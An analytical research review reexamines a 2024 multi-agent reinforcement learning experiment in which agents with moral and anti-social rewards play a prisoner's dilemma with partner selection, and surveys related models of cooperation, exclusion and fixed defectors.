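When 5% of moves are random, an agent that has settled on cooperation cooperates 97.5% of the time, and one that has settled on defection cooperates 2.5% of the time. The lower end of each range in the table is the value if the variable agents always prefer defection, and the upper end is the value if they always prefer cooperation.

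| Majority type | Mostly cooperate | Mostly defect | Variable | Rate expected from the mix | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 10 | 3 | 3 | 62–80% | About 70% |
| Kind | 10 | 3 | 3 | 62–80% | About 70% |
| Deontological | 10 | 3 | 3 | 62–80% | About 60% |
| Anti-utilitarian | 3 | 10 | 3 | 20–38% | Lowest of the nine |

The utilitarian and kind populations fall in the middle of the expected range, which leaves little for influence between agents to explain. The design also limits how much agents can influence each other in these populations. With a utilitarian majority, only the selfish agent and the three variable agents have rewards that could make them respond to others' behaviour.

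The population with a deontological majority is the exception. It has the same mix as the utilitarian and kind populations, but its cooperation rate is about ten percentage points lower, at the very bottom of the expected range. The deontological agents learned very early to cooperate almost all the time, so their own defection does not explain the shortfall. Tennant and colleagues attribute it to how these agents choose partners. Deontological agents tend to pick anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents, who then defect against them.

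This can lower the cooperation rate even if no agent changes its behaviour. Suppose the 11 pro-social agents always cooperate and the other five always defect. Each agent picks one partner per episode, so 69% of the pickers' moves are cooperative. For the overall rate to be 60%, only about 51% of the chosen partners' moves can be cooperative. The five defectors, who are 31% of the population, would then have to be chosen about 49% of the time. This assumes that the cooperation rate counts every move, so agents who play more games have more weight.

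The interaction in this population is therefore real, but it need not involve any spread of defection. The defectors may simply play more often.

### The selfish learners

Selfish agents are the best test of how other agents influence a learner, because they have no moral reward that fixes their behaviour. Eight of the nine populations contain only one selfish agent, so the evidence for each of those eight comes from 20 selfish learners, one per run.

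In most populations the selfish agent learned to defect most of the time and ended with a cooperation rate slightly above 5%. Tennant and colleagues treat 5% as the level that random moves would produce, but exploration alone accounts for only 2.5%, at most half of the observed rate.

They suggest that the agent cooperates to attract partners. The learning rule makes this difficult because each update uses only the reward from a single game, not the number of games the agent plays. Attracting more partners gives the agent more games to learn from, but doesn't by itself raise its estimate of the value of cooperating. A good reputation could still affect learning indirectly by changing which partners the agent meets.

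With a utilitarian majority, the selfish agent cooperated more at first, but its cooperation rate fell to 10% in the second half of training, when ten of the other 15 agents were reliable cooperators. Selfish agents can therefore learn to defect without a hostile majority, because they earn 4 points a game by exploiting cooperators who never retaliate.

In the population with an equality-seeking majority, by contrast, the selfish agent cooperated about 40% of the time, roughly as often as the equality-seekers. Tennant and colleagues conclude that the equality-seekers' behaviour must have steered the selfish agent towards a similar rate. A partner who cooperates 40% of the time does not in itself give a selfish agent a reason to cooperate, since defection earns one point more in every game.

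One possible explanation is reciprocity. An equality-seeker gains by matching its partner's move, and its only clue to that move is the partner's previous one. If it learns to copy the previous move, it is playing tit for tat. Equality-seekers would then cooperate more with a selfish agent that has recently cooperated than with one that has recently defected, and the selfish agent could learn to associate cooperating with higher payoffs. Testing this would require data on how equality-seekers respond to each previous move, not just their average cooperation rate.

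The 40% is also an average over 20 runs, so it could describe agents that keep switching between cooperation and defection, or a mixture of cooperative and uncooperative runs. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) gives some support to the second possibility. In its mathematical model of partner selection, which uses a different learning algorithm, learners end up close to either pure cooperation or pure defection in the long run. If the same happened here, the selfish agent could have mostly cooperated in eight runs and mostly defected in the other 12.

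The figure also changed between versions of the paper. In an early version, Tennant and colleagues reported that the selfish agent and the equality-seekers each cooperated about 50% of the time. In both versions, the selfish agent cooperates far more in this population than in any other, so that finding is more reliable than the exact percentage.

*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) studies influence between groups more directly, using a model where agents have reputations. In this model, a defecting majority leads a minority group to defect, but the inverse does not hold. In the 2024 experiment with moral rewards, however, utilitarian, deontological and kind agents kept cooperating even as a small minority among defectors, because their rewards gave them no incentive to stop.

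### Payoffs, equality and the worst-off player

For each game, Tennant and colleagues also measured the collective payoff, the equality of the two payoffs and the lower of the two. The equality measure is the same as the equality-seeking agent's reward.

| Outcome of one game | Collective payoff | Equality | Lower payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| One defects, one cooperates | 4 | 0 | 0 |
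| Both defect | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The collective payoff in this game follows directly from the cooperation rate, because each cooperative move adds two points to the total. An episode of 16 games yields 32 points if everyone defects and 96 if everyone cooperates. A cooperation rate of 70% corresponds to about 77 points and a rate of 60% to about 70.

Equality is a more misleading measure, because two players who both defect get 1 point each and so score a perfect 1. It compares the two payoffs but does not account for how low they are. A population in which everyone always defects would be perfectly equal and earn a third of what it could have earned. Populations with anti-utilitarian and aggressive majorities therefore scored high on equality, as did those with utilitarian and kind majorities, where mutual cooperation was common. Equality was lower with selfish, deontological, malicious-deontological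 and inequality-seeking majorities, because one player often exploited the other.

The equality-seeking majority had the highest equality, but its average never rose above 0.7. Because each game scores either 0 or 1, one player exploited the other in at least 30% of games. In a population that cooperates half of the time, random pairing would give an average of 0.5, so the equality-seekers matched their partners more often than chance. Tennant and colleagues attributed this equality largely to mutual defection in the early version of their paper, and equally to mutual cooperation and mutual defection in the later version.

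The lower of the two players' payoffs in each game helps to distinguish equality in which both do well from equality in which both do badly. It averaged about 1.5 in the populations with utilitarian and kind majorities and was also relatively high in the one with an equality-seeking majority. In the other six populations it was between 0.5 and 1. Constant mutual defection would give exactly 1, so an average below 1 means that some players were exploited and earned nothing. An average of 0.5 requires this to have happened in at least half of the games.

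The cooperation rate and the lower payoff together also give a rough idea of who met whom. If the cooperation rate is 70% and the lower payoff averages 1.5, both players cooperated in just under half of the games, one exploited the other in about 45%, and both defected in the remaining 7% or 8%. If players who cooperate 70% of the time met at random, the shares would be 49%, 42% and 9%. The reported figures are too rounded to show a small difference, but they suggest that partner choice in these two populations did little to help cooperators find one another or avoid defectors.

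### What each type earned

Selfish and anti-social agents earned more game points over all of training than pro-social agents, and deontological agents earned the least. Anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents did especially well in populations with a deontological majority, because many deontological agents picked them as partners and then cooperated. The anti-social agents weren't seeking this advantage. It also didn't make them more numerous, though it could have in a population where agents copy high earners.

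These are totals, not averages per game, and they include games in which another agent did the picking. An agent can therefore have a high total because it does well in each game or because it plays many games. Tennant and colleagues do not separate these two causes, which affects how to interpret their results on intrinsic reward.

Once the aggressive agent has learned to defect, it earns nearly the same intrinsic reward in every game and every population. Yet its total was highest in the population with a deontological majority. Tennant and colleagues say this is because it exploited cooperative partners, but exploiting a partner brings an aggressive agent no extra intrinsic reward. The more likely reason is that it played more games.

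The number of games has the opposite effect on anti-utilitarian agents. Their reward is negative in every game, so each extra game lowers their total. They had high intrinsic reward in most populations, but not with a deontological majority. Tennant and colleagues explain that it is hard to keep the collective payoff low among such cooperative agents. But utilitarian agents also cooperate nearly all the time, and the anti-utilitarian agent's reward was not similarly low among them. The anti-utilitarian agent is popular with deontological agents and so has to play more games, which would explain the difference.

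Pro-social agents other than the deontological type had their highest intrinsic reward when an anti-social type was in the majority. A utilitarian agent gets 6 from a game with another cooperator but only 4 from a game with a defector, so it would need to play at least 1.5 times as many games among defectors to have a higher total. This is plausible because several types look for cooperators, which are scarce in such a population.

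Intrinsic rewards are also hard to compare between types, because Tennant and colleagues rescaled each type's total so that its worst population counts as 0 and its best as 1. A low score for kind agents therefore means only that they earned much less in most populations than in their best one. It doesn't show that they achieved their aim less often than anti-utilitarian agents, which scored high.

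### Why some types learn faster

Anti-utilitarian agents settled on defection faster than utilitarian agents settled on cooperation. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the likely reason is the game's payoffs for defection. But the two types' rewards are exact opposites, and each type's better move earns it 2 more than the other move, so the size of the incentive can't explain the difference.

The sign of the rewards may explain it. The networks begin with estimates close to zero for both moves. If a utilitarian agent first defects against a cooperator, it earns 4, its estimate for defection rises above its estimate for cooperation, and it keeps defecting until a random move makes it cooperate. If an anti-utilitarian agent first cooperates with a cooperator, it gets −6, its estimate for cooperation falls below zero, and it tries defection next. Because all of this agent's rewards are negative,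 each move looks worse after the agent has tried it, so it soon tries both. Researchers sometimes start learners with optimistic estimates to get this effect. The effect may be weaker here than in a simple table of Q-values, because updating one estimate in a neural network also changes others.

Differences in scale could also matter. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that an agent receives in every game has a long-run value 100 times its value in a single game. The table shows the long-run values for agents that have already learned their best move.

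| Agent and partners | Reward per game | Long-run value | Advantage of the better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, among cooperators | 6 | 600 | 2 |
| Anti-utilitarian, among defectors | −2 | −200 | 2 |
| Kind or aggressive, any partners | 5 | 500 | 5 |
| Deontological, any partners | 0 | 0 | 5, if the partner cooperated last time |

A utilitarian agent's estimates have to climb from about zero to several hundred, while its choice depends on a difference of only 2. A deontological agent earns nothing when it behaves well, so its estimates start near the right level and it only has to learn the penalty for defecting. This fits the results, in which deontological agents reached full cooperation very quickly and utilitarian agents took much longer.

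Kind agents defected more and more at first and only later learned to cooperate. Tennant and colleagues link this to a period in which defecting made an agent more likely to attract partners. This explanation is not fully convincing, because a kind agent that defects to get more games gives up the reward that would make those games worth having. Aggressive agents showed the opposite pattern and cooperated often at the start. Both types began by moving away from their own best behaviour, so the cause may be the learning process they share, in which long-run values are large and the differences between moves are small.

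### The missing control

The experiment can't show how much the anti-social agents reduce cooperation, because every population contains at least four of them. The populations with pro-social and selfish majorities have four, and those with anti-social majorities have 11. No population has a number in between, so the experiment can't reveal a threshold either.

In a control without the four anti-social agents, the population with a utilitarian majority would have ten reliable cooperators among 12 agents. Its cooperation rate would rise from about 70% to between 82% and 90% just because fewer defectors were left. Only a rate above 90% would be a sign that the anti-social agents had also made others less cooperative.

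Replacing the four anti-social agents would be more informative than removing them, since the population would stay the same size. Replacing them with selfish agents would show whether the anti-social aim matters or whether any agent that tends to defect has the same effect. Replacing them with agents that always defect would show whether it matters that anti-social agents learn.

The closest the experiment comes to such a test is comparing the selfish and anti-utilitarian majorities, which differ only in whether seven of the agents are selfish or anti-utilitarian. Both populations have ten agents that mostly defect and three that reliably cooperate, so their cooperation rates should be similar. However, one player often exploited the other in the population with a selfish majority, whereas both players usually defected in the one with an anti-utilitarian majority. An exploitative game yields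 4 points in total and mutual defection yields 2, so replacing the selfish agents with anti-utilitarian ones reduces the collective payoff.

*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2020) describes a separate experiment without anti-social agents, in which every agent was selfish. Cooperation emerged when the agents could choose their partners. In the mixed populations of 2024, selfish agents mostly defected under a similar selection mechanism. This difference cannot be attributed to the anti-social agents alone, because the mixed populations also contain agents that cooperate unconditionally. These are easy to exploit, so selfish agents have less need of a good reputation.

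### Related research since 2024

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication or direct criticism of the experiment, although Tennant and colleagues have made their code public. A replication should use the set-up in the paper, because their conference poster prints the payoffs from their 2023 study and counts eight populations instead of nine. With the 2023 payoffs, exploitation would score 0.4 for equality instead of 0.

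Two studies from 2026 examine assumptions behind the 2024 experiment, though neither includes anti-social agents. In that experiment, every agent knows everyone else's last move, which allows some agents to seek out cooperators and others to seek out defectors. Russell, Leung and Turrini drop this assumption in *Defection at First Sight*. Their self-interested agents can leave a partner and then get a new one at random.

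The other study, *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, finds that partner selection can lead to cooperation only if agents in the population differ enough in how often they cooperate. Mixed populations of moral and anti-social agents easily meet this condition, yet their selfish members mostly learned to defect. The theory assumes that all agents follow a given selection rule, whereas in the 2024 experiment agents learn whom to pick, and some learn to prefer defectors.

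## How partner choice directs the harm

Selfish agents that can choose their partners have a reason to cooperate if most other agents look for cooperators. Several of the moral and anti-social rewards make agents prefer different partners, and these preferences determine who meets the defectors.

### How selfish learners come to cooperate

Anastassacos and colleagues studied populations of selfish Q-learners with the same payoffs as in the 2024 study and a similar selection procedure. An agent could not refuse a partner that picked it. In a control with random pairing, the agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. With partner choice, they went through four phases:

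- At first, agents picked partners almost blindly. A cooperative record brought no benefit, so nearly all of them learned to defect.
- From about episode 2,500, they picked partners who had just cooperated and then defected against them. Exploitation rose and mutual defection fell steeply.
- From about episode 5,000, more agents played tit for tat and exploitation declined. Mutual cooperation rose steadily from episode 7,500 and became the most common outcome around episode 10,000.
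- After about episode 15,000, most games ended in mutual cooperation and most agents played tit for tat.

In the second phase, attracting partners is worth little. Most pickers choose cooperators, then defect and leave them with nothing. In one example from episode 2,500, the cooperators received most of the picks but earned about as much as everyone else.

Tit for tat changes this because its players also retaliate against strangers with a bad record. A picker whose last move was defection now earns 1 from such a partner instead of 4, while a picker who cooperates and has a good record earns 3. This gives pickers a reason to cooperate, which makes them worth attracting, since each cooperative visitor brings 3 points and cooperating in a game lowers a player's score by only 1.

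However, an agent that punishes a defector attracts fewer partners in the next episode. The record shows its last move but not the reason for it, so it looks like a defector itself. Agents that always cooperated avoided this problem and earned the most, although they relied on others to do the punishing.

The outcome also depended on how much the agents explored. They went through the phases faster when they made more random moves, but they cooperated less in the end. When they made too few, they failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

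Unconditional cooperators have some protection when information is limited, because a constant defector that sees only one past move cannot distinguish them from tit-for-tat players who have recently cooperated. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, tested what happens when selfish agents also know who their partner is during play. With a one-move history, fewer than 30% of games ended in mutual cooperation, clearly less than without identities. Defectors could find the unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that retaliated. With histories of five or ten moves, mutual cooperation rose above 50%, and the difference between playing with and without identities was no longer statistically clear.

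### Which partners each reward favours

Partner choice encourages cooperation only if pickers prefer cooperators and agents benefit from being picked. Anti-social rewards can undermine both conditions. For example, an anti-utilitarian agent prefers to pick defectors, and because it gets a negative reward from every game, it does not benefit from being picked.

The table shows each type's reward with a partner who always cooperates and with one who always defects. It leaves out random moves.

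| Type and its own move | Reward with a cooperator | Reward with a defector | Better partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, defects | 4 | 1 | Cooperator |
| Utilitarian, cooperates | 6 | 4 | Cooperator |
| Kind, cooperates | 5 | 5 | No preference |
| Deontological, cooperates | 0 | 0 | No preference |
| Equality-seeking, cooperates | 1 | 0 | Cooperator |
| Equality-seeking, defects | 0 | 1 | Defector |
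| Anti-utilitarian, defects | −4 | −2 | Defector |
| Malicious-deontological, defects | 5 | 0 | Cooperator |
| Inequality-seeking, cooperates | 0 | 1 | Defector |
| Inequality-seeking, defects | 1 | 0 | Cooperator |
| Aggressive, defects | 5 | 5 | No preference |

The malicious-deontological and anti-utilitarian agents can both do well by defecting, but they harm different partners. The malicious-deontological agent looks for cooperators to exploit. The anti-utilitarian agent avoids cooperators when it chooses a partner, so it mostly picks other defectors, who earn 1 point each.

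Partner choices in the 2024 experiment mostly fit these predictions. In the population with a selfish majority, the malicious-deontological agent learned to avoid selfish agents and preferred cooperators such as the deontological and kind agents. Those two types were also chosen often when malicious-deontological agents were in the majority, and the malicious-deontological agents did not favour one another.

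Selfish agents picked deontological and kind partners, which are easy to exploit, but they also picked utilitarian and inequality-seeking agents fairly often. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the latter two types had learned to cooperate with defectors. This makes sense for the inequality-seeker, which earns its full reward when a selfish agent exploits it.

The aggressive agent's partner choices are harder to explain. Most types in the same population picked selfish agents about as often as other partners, but the aggressive agent did not, even though it earns 5 by defecting against anyone. It may have developed a preference while it was still learning to defect. If it defected more reliably after one kind of partner move than after the other, it would have earned more with partners who had just made that move.

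### Why deontological agents pick defectors

Tennant and colleagues trace the preference for anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners in the population with a deontological majority to the narrowness of the deontological norm. The preference arises as follows:

1. A deontological agent loses 5 points when it defects against a partner whose last move was cooperation. In every other case its reward is 0, which is the most it can get.
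2. The agent learns to cooperate, but random moves still make it defect in 2.5% of its games.
3. An accidental defection costs it 5 points if the partner cooperated last time and nothing if the partner defected.
4. The partner network learns from the same reward as the playing network, so it learns that defectors are the safer choice.
5. The partner defects and usually earns 4 game points, while the deontological agent earns none. The agent's reward is still 0, so it has no reason to choose differently next time.

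Suppose a deontological agent can pick either a kind agent that has just cooperated or an aggressive agent that has just defected. If all three make random moves 5% of the time, the average results are:

| Partner picked | Deontological agent's reward | Deontological agent's game payoff | Partner's game payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind agent | −0.125 | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Aggressive agent | 0 | 0.10 | 3.90 |

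The deontological agent avoids an average penalty of 0.125 by picking the aggressive agent, but it gives up 2.85 game points. The pair's collective payoff falls from 5.9 to 4. If all eight deontological agents picked the same aggressive agent in one episode, that agent would collect about 31 points from those games, and they would collect less than 1 in total.

An average penalty of 0.125 is a weak signal, but it is stronger early in training. An agent that still defects half the time loses an average of 2.5 points per game with partners who have just cooperated. The preference for defectors may therefore form before the agent has fully learned to cooperate, and later rewards do little to change it.

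Tennant and colleagues describe the behaviour as apparently self-sabotaging. It does hurt the agent's game payoff, but it earns the agent a high score on the reward it learns from. The fault is in that reward, which measures how the agent treats its partner but not what the partner does to the agent or to anyone else.

In most of the exploitative games in this population, the victim had picked the exploiter. Tennant and colleagues also write that many anti-social agents learned to seek out deontological ones. The anti-utilitarian agent instead avoided them and tended to pick the aggressive agent, but it could still exploit deontological agents because they kept picking it.

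The comparison with kind agents supports this explanation. Kind agents cooperate about as reliably as deontological agents, but their reward gives them no reason to prefer defectors, and the population where they were the majority cooperated more.

### Possible repairs

Tennant and colleagues did not test ways of removing this fault. The predictions below follow from the rewards and still need experiments.

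One option is to reward the agent for keeping the norm instead of penalising it for breaking the norm. The agent would earn 5 for cooperating with a partner who cooperated last time and 0 otherwise. Cooperating with such a partner would still earn 5 points more than defecting, so the incentives during play would not change. But the agent would average 4.875 with partners who had just cooperated and 0 with those who had just defected, so it would look for cooperators. The malicious-deontological reward has the same form and already makes its agents seek out cooperators. The agent might learn more slowly, as utilitarian agents do, because their long-run values are also large.

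Another option is to keep the norm for playing but train the partner network on game payoffs. In the example above, the agent would then compare a payoff of 2.95 with one of 0.10 and pick the kind agent.

A third approach adds a fraction *w* of the agent's own game payoff to its reward. The norm allows the agent to defect against a partner who defected last time, and doing so would now earn it an extra *w*. If *w* is below 5, it would still cooperate with partners who had just cooperated, so it would play tit-for-tat. It would average 1.05 game points with the aggressive agent and 2.95 with the kind one. This difference of 1.9 points, multiplied by *w*, exceeds the penalty of 0.125 when *w* is above about 0.07, so a small weight should be enough. The population would also gain agents that retaliate, which cooperation depended on in the 2020 experiment.

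Eliminating random moves would help less. A deontological agent that never defected by accident would earn 0 with everyone, so it would have no reason to avoid or prefer cooperators. It could therefore keep a preference for defectors that it had learned earlier.

Letting agents refuse a partner would not solve the problem either. A deontological agent would still pick defectors, and an aggressive agent would accept because it earns 5 in every game. Deontological agents might even refuse cooperators, since they can be penalized only in games with partners who have just cooperated.

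### Leaving after a defection

The selection rule could also leave agents no choice of partner. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* analyses a rule called out-for-tat, under which two agents stay together only if both cooperate. Otherwise, the learner gets a new partner at random.

The agents in this model have no memory and cannot see one another's records. Each has a single probability of cooperating and adjusts it with a policy-gradient method, which makes a move more likely when high rewards follow it.

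The rule changes which opponents a learner faces. Suppose half the population always cooperates and the other half always defects. If the learner cooperates in the first round, it has a 50% chance of having met a cooperator, whom it keeps. If it met a defector, it gets a new partner, who is a cooperator half of the time. Its chance of having a cooperative partner in the second round is therefore 75%. If it defects in the first round, it always gets a new partner, so the chance is only 50%.

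The difference of 0.25 is the variance of the cooperation probabilities in this population. If everyone cooperated with the same probability, the variance would be zero, a new partner would be no worse than the old one, and the learner would lose nothing by defecting.

Let *b* be the benefit of a partner's cooperation and *c* the cost of one's own. Over two rounds, the learner's total incentive to cooperate is

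b × variance − 2c.

In the 2024 prisoner's dilemma, *b* is 3 and *c* is 1. With a variance of 0.25, the total is 0.75 − 2 = −1.25, so the learner moves towards defection. Since 0.25 is the highest possible variance, two rounds can favour cooperation only if *b* is more than eight times *c*. The paper gives the condition as four times, which does not match its formula.

Longer partnerships strengthen the incentive to cooperate. Suppose a learner that normally cooperates has found a partner that always cooperates, and many rounds remain. Defecting once gains the learner 1 point but ends the partnership. On average, it then meets one defector before finding another cooperator, and loses 3 points as a result. So cooperating is now better, even with the 2024 payoffs.

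The reverse rule, which keeps only pairs of defectors together, gives the same incentive over two rounds, because it punishes a defector by leaving it with another defector. The analysis predicts that everyone ends up defecting under rules that ignore the agents' moves, such as always staying or always switching.

In simulations with 1,000 learners, both out-for-tat and its reverse produced a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors. The simulations used *b* = 3 and *c* = 0.1, so cooperators gave up a tenth as much as in the 2024 game. A higher learning rate also helped, because it made identical agents diverge and so created the variance that the rule depends on.

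The analysis assumes that all learners are selfish, but some of its conclusions hold without this assumption. How the rule changes a learner's opponents depends only on their moves, so a selfish learner has the same incentive whether the cooperators and defectors around it are selfish, moral or fixed.

An anti-social learner responds differently to the same change in opponents. If half the population cooperates and the 2024 payoffs apply, cooperating immediately lowers an anti-utilitarian agent's reward by 2 points. It also raises the chance of a cooperative partner in the next round by 25 percentage points, which lowers the agent's reward by another 0.5 points on average. The rule therefore strengthens its incentive to defect. An aggressive agent's incentive stays the same, because it earns 5 points by defecting against any opponent.

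A malicious-deontological agent could cooperate in the first round to lure partners, then defect in the second. It would earn nothing in the first round and an average of 3.75 in the second, less than the 5 it would earn by defecting in both.

The prediction that cooperation can rise throughout a population therefore depends on learners following their own payoffs. The rule can still protect cooperators from agents whose behaviour it cannot change. In the half-and-half population, an agent that always cooperates has a 50% probability of having a cooperative partner in the first round, 75% in the second and 87.5% in the third. For an agent that always defects, the probability stays at 50%.

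Imposing the rule should also prevent deontological agents from repeatedly picking defectors. In the population where they are the majority, only five of a deontological agent's 15 possible partners are selfish or anti-social, and the rule would separate the agent from any that defected. No experiment has yet combined the rule with these agents.

The real effect could be stronger than in the model. The model draws each new partner from the whole population, but cooperators who stay together are not available to anyone else. An agent looking for a new partner would then meet mostly defectors. As a result, selfish learners would lose more by defecting, and anti-social agents would be left mostly with one another.

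### Exclusion as a protection

Agents can also protect themselves by refusing to play. In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023) studied pairs of learners that could cut the link between them. A link lasted only if both agents agreed to keep it. Each agent received a reward of 1 when both cooperated. When only one cooperated, the defector received 2 and the cooperator lost 1. Both received 0 when both defected or when they had no link.

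In one set of runs, one agent always cooperated but learned when to keep the link. When the agents could reconsider the link every round, mutual cooperation emerged, declined after about 100,000 episodes, and then recovered. When they could reconsider it only every second round, or never, the other agent exploited the cooperator and mutual cooperation collapsed.

Letting agents decide on their links every second round was not enough, perhaps because a defector could hide its defections. Each agent saw only the previous round's moves, so a defector could defect just after a decision about the link and cooperate just before the next one. The cooperator would lose 1 point and then gain 1, averaging 0, which is no worse than having no link.

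Exclusion did not create cooperation on its own. When both agents learned how to play from scratch, they failed to cooperate even if they could reconsider the link in every round. Ueshima and colleagues also tested a fixed policy of keeping links with cooperators and cutting them with defectors, but this was not enough to produce cooperation either. They concluded that agents learn to exclude defectors once some cooperation exists, and that exclusion then reinforces cooperation.

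The protected cooperator in this experiment plays much like a deontological agent, but it bases its decisions about links on its own game payoff. It loses a point when exploited, so it can learn to leave. This is some evidence for training the partner network on game payoffs, although the experiment involved only two agents and neither was anti-social. Leaving would also be less attractive under the 2024 payoffs, where an exploited cooperator earns 0. If missing a game also earned 0, the cooperator would gain by leaving only if it could find a better partner.

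The threat of exclusion can deter an agent only if the agent gains from playing. A selfish agent earns 1 or 4 points each time it defects, so it loses reward when others refuse to play with it. An anti-utilitarian agent gets −2 or −4 for defecting. If a missed game counted as 0, exclusion would leave this agent better off, though it would still stop the agent from exploiting anyone.

Too much exclusion can also help an anti-utilitarian agent. In *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues simulated evolving populations whose members could choose and refuse partners. Most populations evolved almost full cooperation. But when agents were intolerant of defection, or when the penalties for refusal and isolation were small, some populations ended up with every agent isolated. If nobody plays, nobody earns anything from cooperation,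 which is the best possible outcome for an anti-utilitarian agent.

Ashlock and colleagues note that defectors in a large population may escape punishment by moving from partner to partner, but in a small population they risk running out of partners.

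## How many fixed defectors cooperation can bear

Agents that cannot choose or leave their partners meet defectors in proportion to the defectors' share of the population, so the damage depends on that share. This damage is easiest to calculate if we treat an anti-social learner that has settled on defection as a fixed defector.

Fixed defectors are a good approximation of aggressive and anti-utilitarian agents but a poor one of the other two types, which keep responding to their partners. Inequality-seeking agents should cooperate more as fixed defectors become common, and malicious-deontological agents need cooperators to defect against. In the 2024 population with an anti-utilitarian majority, nine of the 11 anti-social agents, or 56% of the whole population, closely resemble fixed defectors.

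### Pairs that meet repeatedly

Suppose players meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma from the 2024 study. After each round, the pair plays another with probability *w*, so a match lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. A share *z* of the population are fixed defectors, and everyone else plays tit for tat. A player's average total for a whole match is:

| | Partner plays tit for tat | Partner always defects |
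|---|---|---|
| Player plays tit for tat | 3/(1 − w) | w/(1 − w) |
| Player always defects | 4 + w/(1 − w) | 1/(1 − w) |

Against a tit-for-tat partner, playing tit for tat earns (3w − 1)/(1 − w) more than constant defection. Against a fixed defector it earns 1 point less, however long the match lasts, because the defector can exploit it only in the first round. Tit for tat therefore does at least as well as defecting when

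(1 − z)(3w − 1)/(1 − w) ≥ z, or z ≤ (3w − 1)/(2w).

The last column below gives the share of all moves that are cooperative when *z* is at this limit. That share is (1 − z)(1 − wz), because tit-for-tat players always cooperate with one another but cooperate only once with each fixed defector.

| Continuation probability *w* | Average rounds per match | Largest share of fixed defectors | Cooperation rate at that share |
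|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 37.5% |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.25 | 67.5% |

In long matches, reciprocating earns more than defecting even when almost everyone else defects, but by then there is very little cooperation left. At *w* = 0.9, the cooperation rate falls gradually from 82% with one fixed defector in ten players to 28% with five in ten. In short matches, defecting becomes more profitable with far fewer fixed defectors. At *w* = 0.4, two-thirds of moves are still cooperative when *z* reaches 0.25, but beyond that point every tit-for-tat player would earn more by defecting.

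The limit applies to everyone who defects, including ordinary players who have stopped cooperating. Fixed defectors can therefore make cooperation fragile even while it is still worthwhile. For example, if 20% of the population are fixed defectors and *w* is 0.4, cooperation stops being worthwhile once another 5% of the population start to defect.

These limits are optimistic for players who make mistakes. In a long match with rare random errors, two tit-for-tat players repeatedly retaliate against each other and average about 2 points per round instead of 3. The limits also come from comparing complete strategies, whereas many learners change their behaviour in small steps.

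### Learners that change in small steps

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, study players with two adjustable probabilities, one of cooperating after a partner cooperates and one of cooperating after a partner defects. A player's degree of reciprocity is the first probability minus the second, which is about 1 for tit for tat and 0 for a fixed defector. At every step, each learner adjusts both probabilities in the direction that most increases its average payoff against the whole population.

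If cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by *c* and raises its partner's by *b*, cooperating slightly more with a given partner benefits the agent only when that partner's degree of reciprocity exceeds *c*/*b*. This threshold is one third for the 2024 payoffs.

The model contains no fixed defectors, but we can work out their effect from its equations. If a learner that almost always defects becomes slightly more willing to return cooperation in very long matches with the 2024 payoffs, it gains four times as much against a tit-for-tat partner as it loses against a fixed defector. So it will start to reciprocate only if fixed defectors make up less than 80% of its partners. A player who could switch to tit for tat in one step would gain from doing so at almost any share of fixed defectors.

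In simulations with 2,500 learners and *c*/*b* = 1/2, the population ended up defecting when everyone learned at the same speed. When learning speeds varied, it settled on generous tit for tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives some defections. Slow learners stayed willing to reciprocate while fast learners were becoming less willing, and this later made cooperation profitable again. Wolfe and Plotkin also disturbed populations that had reached generous tit for tat, running 500 simulations with varied learning speeds and 500 with a uniform speed. The populations with varied speeds always recovered, and the others never did. However, the simulations tested only temporary outbreaks of defection, which are easier to survive than a permanent share of defectors.

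### Players who copy one another

In models where players copy others, researchers call a player who never changes strategy a zealot. Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, examined zealots who cooperate. Players earn 1 for mutual cooperation, *T* (more than 1) for exploiting a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. For every ordinary player there are *y* zealots. The selection strength *s* runs from 0, where payoffs have no influence on whom players copy, to 1, where their influence is greatest. All ordinary players end up cooperating when

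T ≤ 1 + y/s.

With *T* = 1.5, one zealot for every 20 ordinary players is enough when *s* = 0.1, but it takes one for every two when *s* = 1. Zealots are more effective under weak selection because other players often copy them even though defectors earn more. As evidence that selection among humans is fairly weak, Masuda cites an experiment in which people failed to imitate the most successful player about 30% of the time.

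The equation does not cover defecting zealots, but they would make no difference to this game because the ordinary players all end up defecting without cooperating zealots. Defecting zealots matter only where cooperation could otherwise survive, as it can among tit-for-tat players.

The choice between tit for tat and constant defection over a whole match is a stag hunt whenever *w* is above 1/3. At *w* = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players get 30 each, two defectors get 10 each, and no player in either pair gains by switching alone. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, found a tipping point in this kind of game. In simulations with 10,000 players, ordinary players hardly cooperated when there were few cooperating zealots, but all of them cooperated once zealots made up about 15% of the population.

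Cardillo and Masuda also analysed very large populations playing a stag hunt in which both strategies earn the same when half the population cooperates. The tipping point was about 0.4 zealots per ordinary player (29% of the whole population) under moderate selection and 0.08 (7%) under weak selection.

Their copying rule depends only on the difference between payoffs, which is symmetrical around one half in this stag hunt. The same numbers of defecting zealots should therefore turn a cooperative population to defection. The tit-for-tat game has the same symmetry at *w* = 0.5, where cooperation should survive with up to 50% fixed defectors if the other players always choose the strategy with the highest payoff. If they sometimes copy a worse strategy, they could abandon cooperation at a much lower share.

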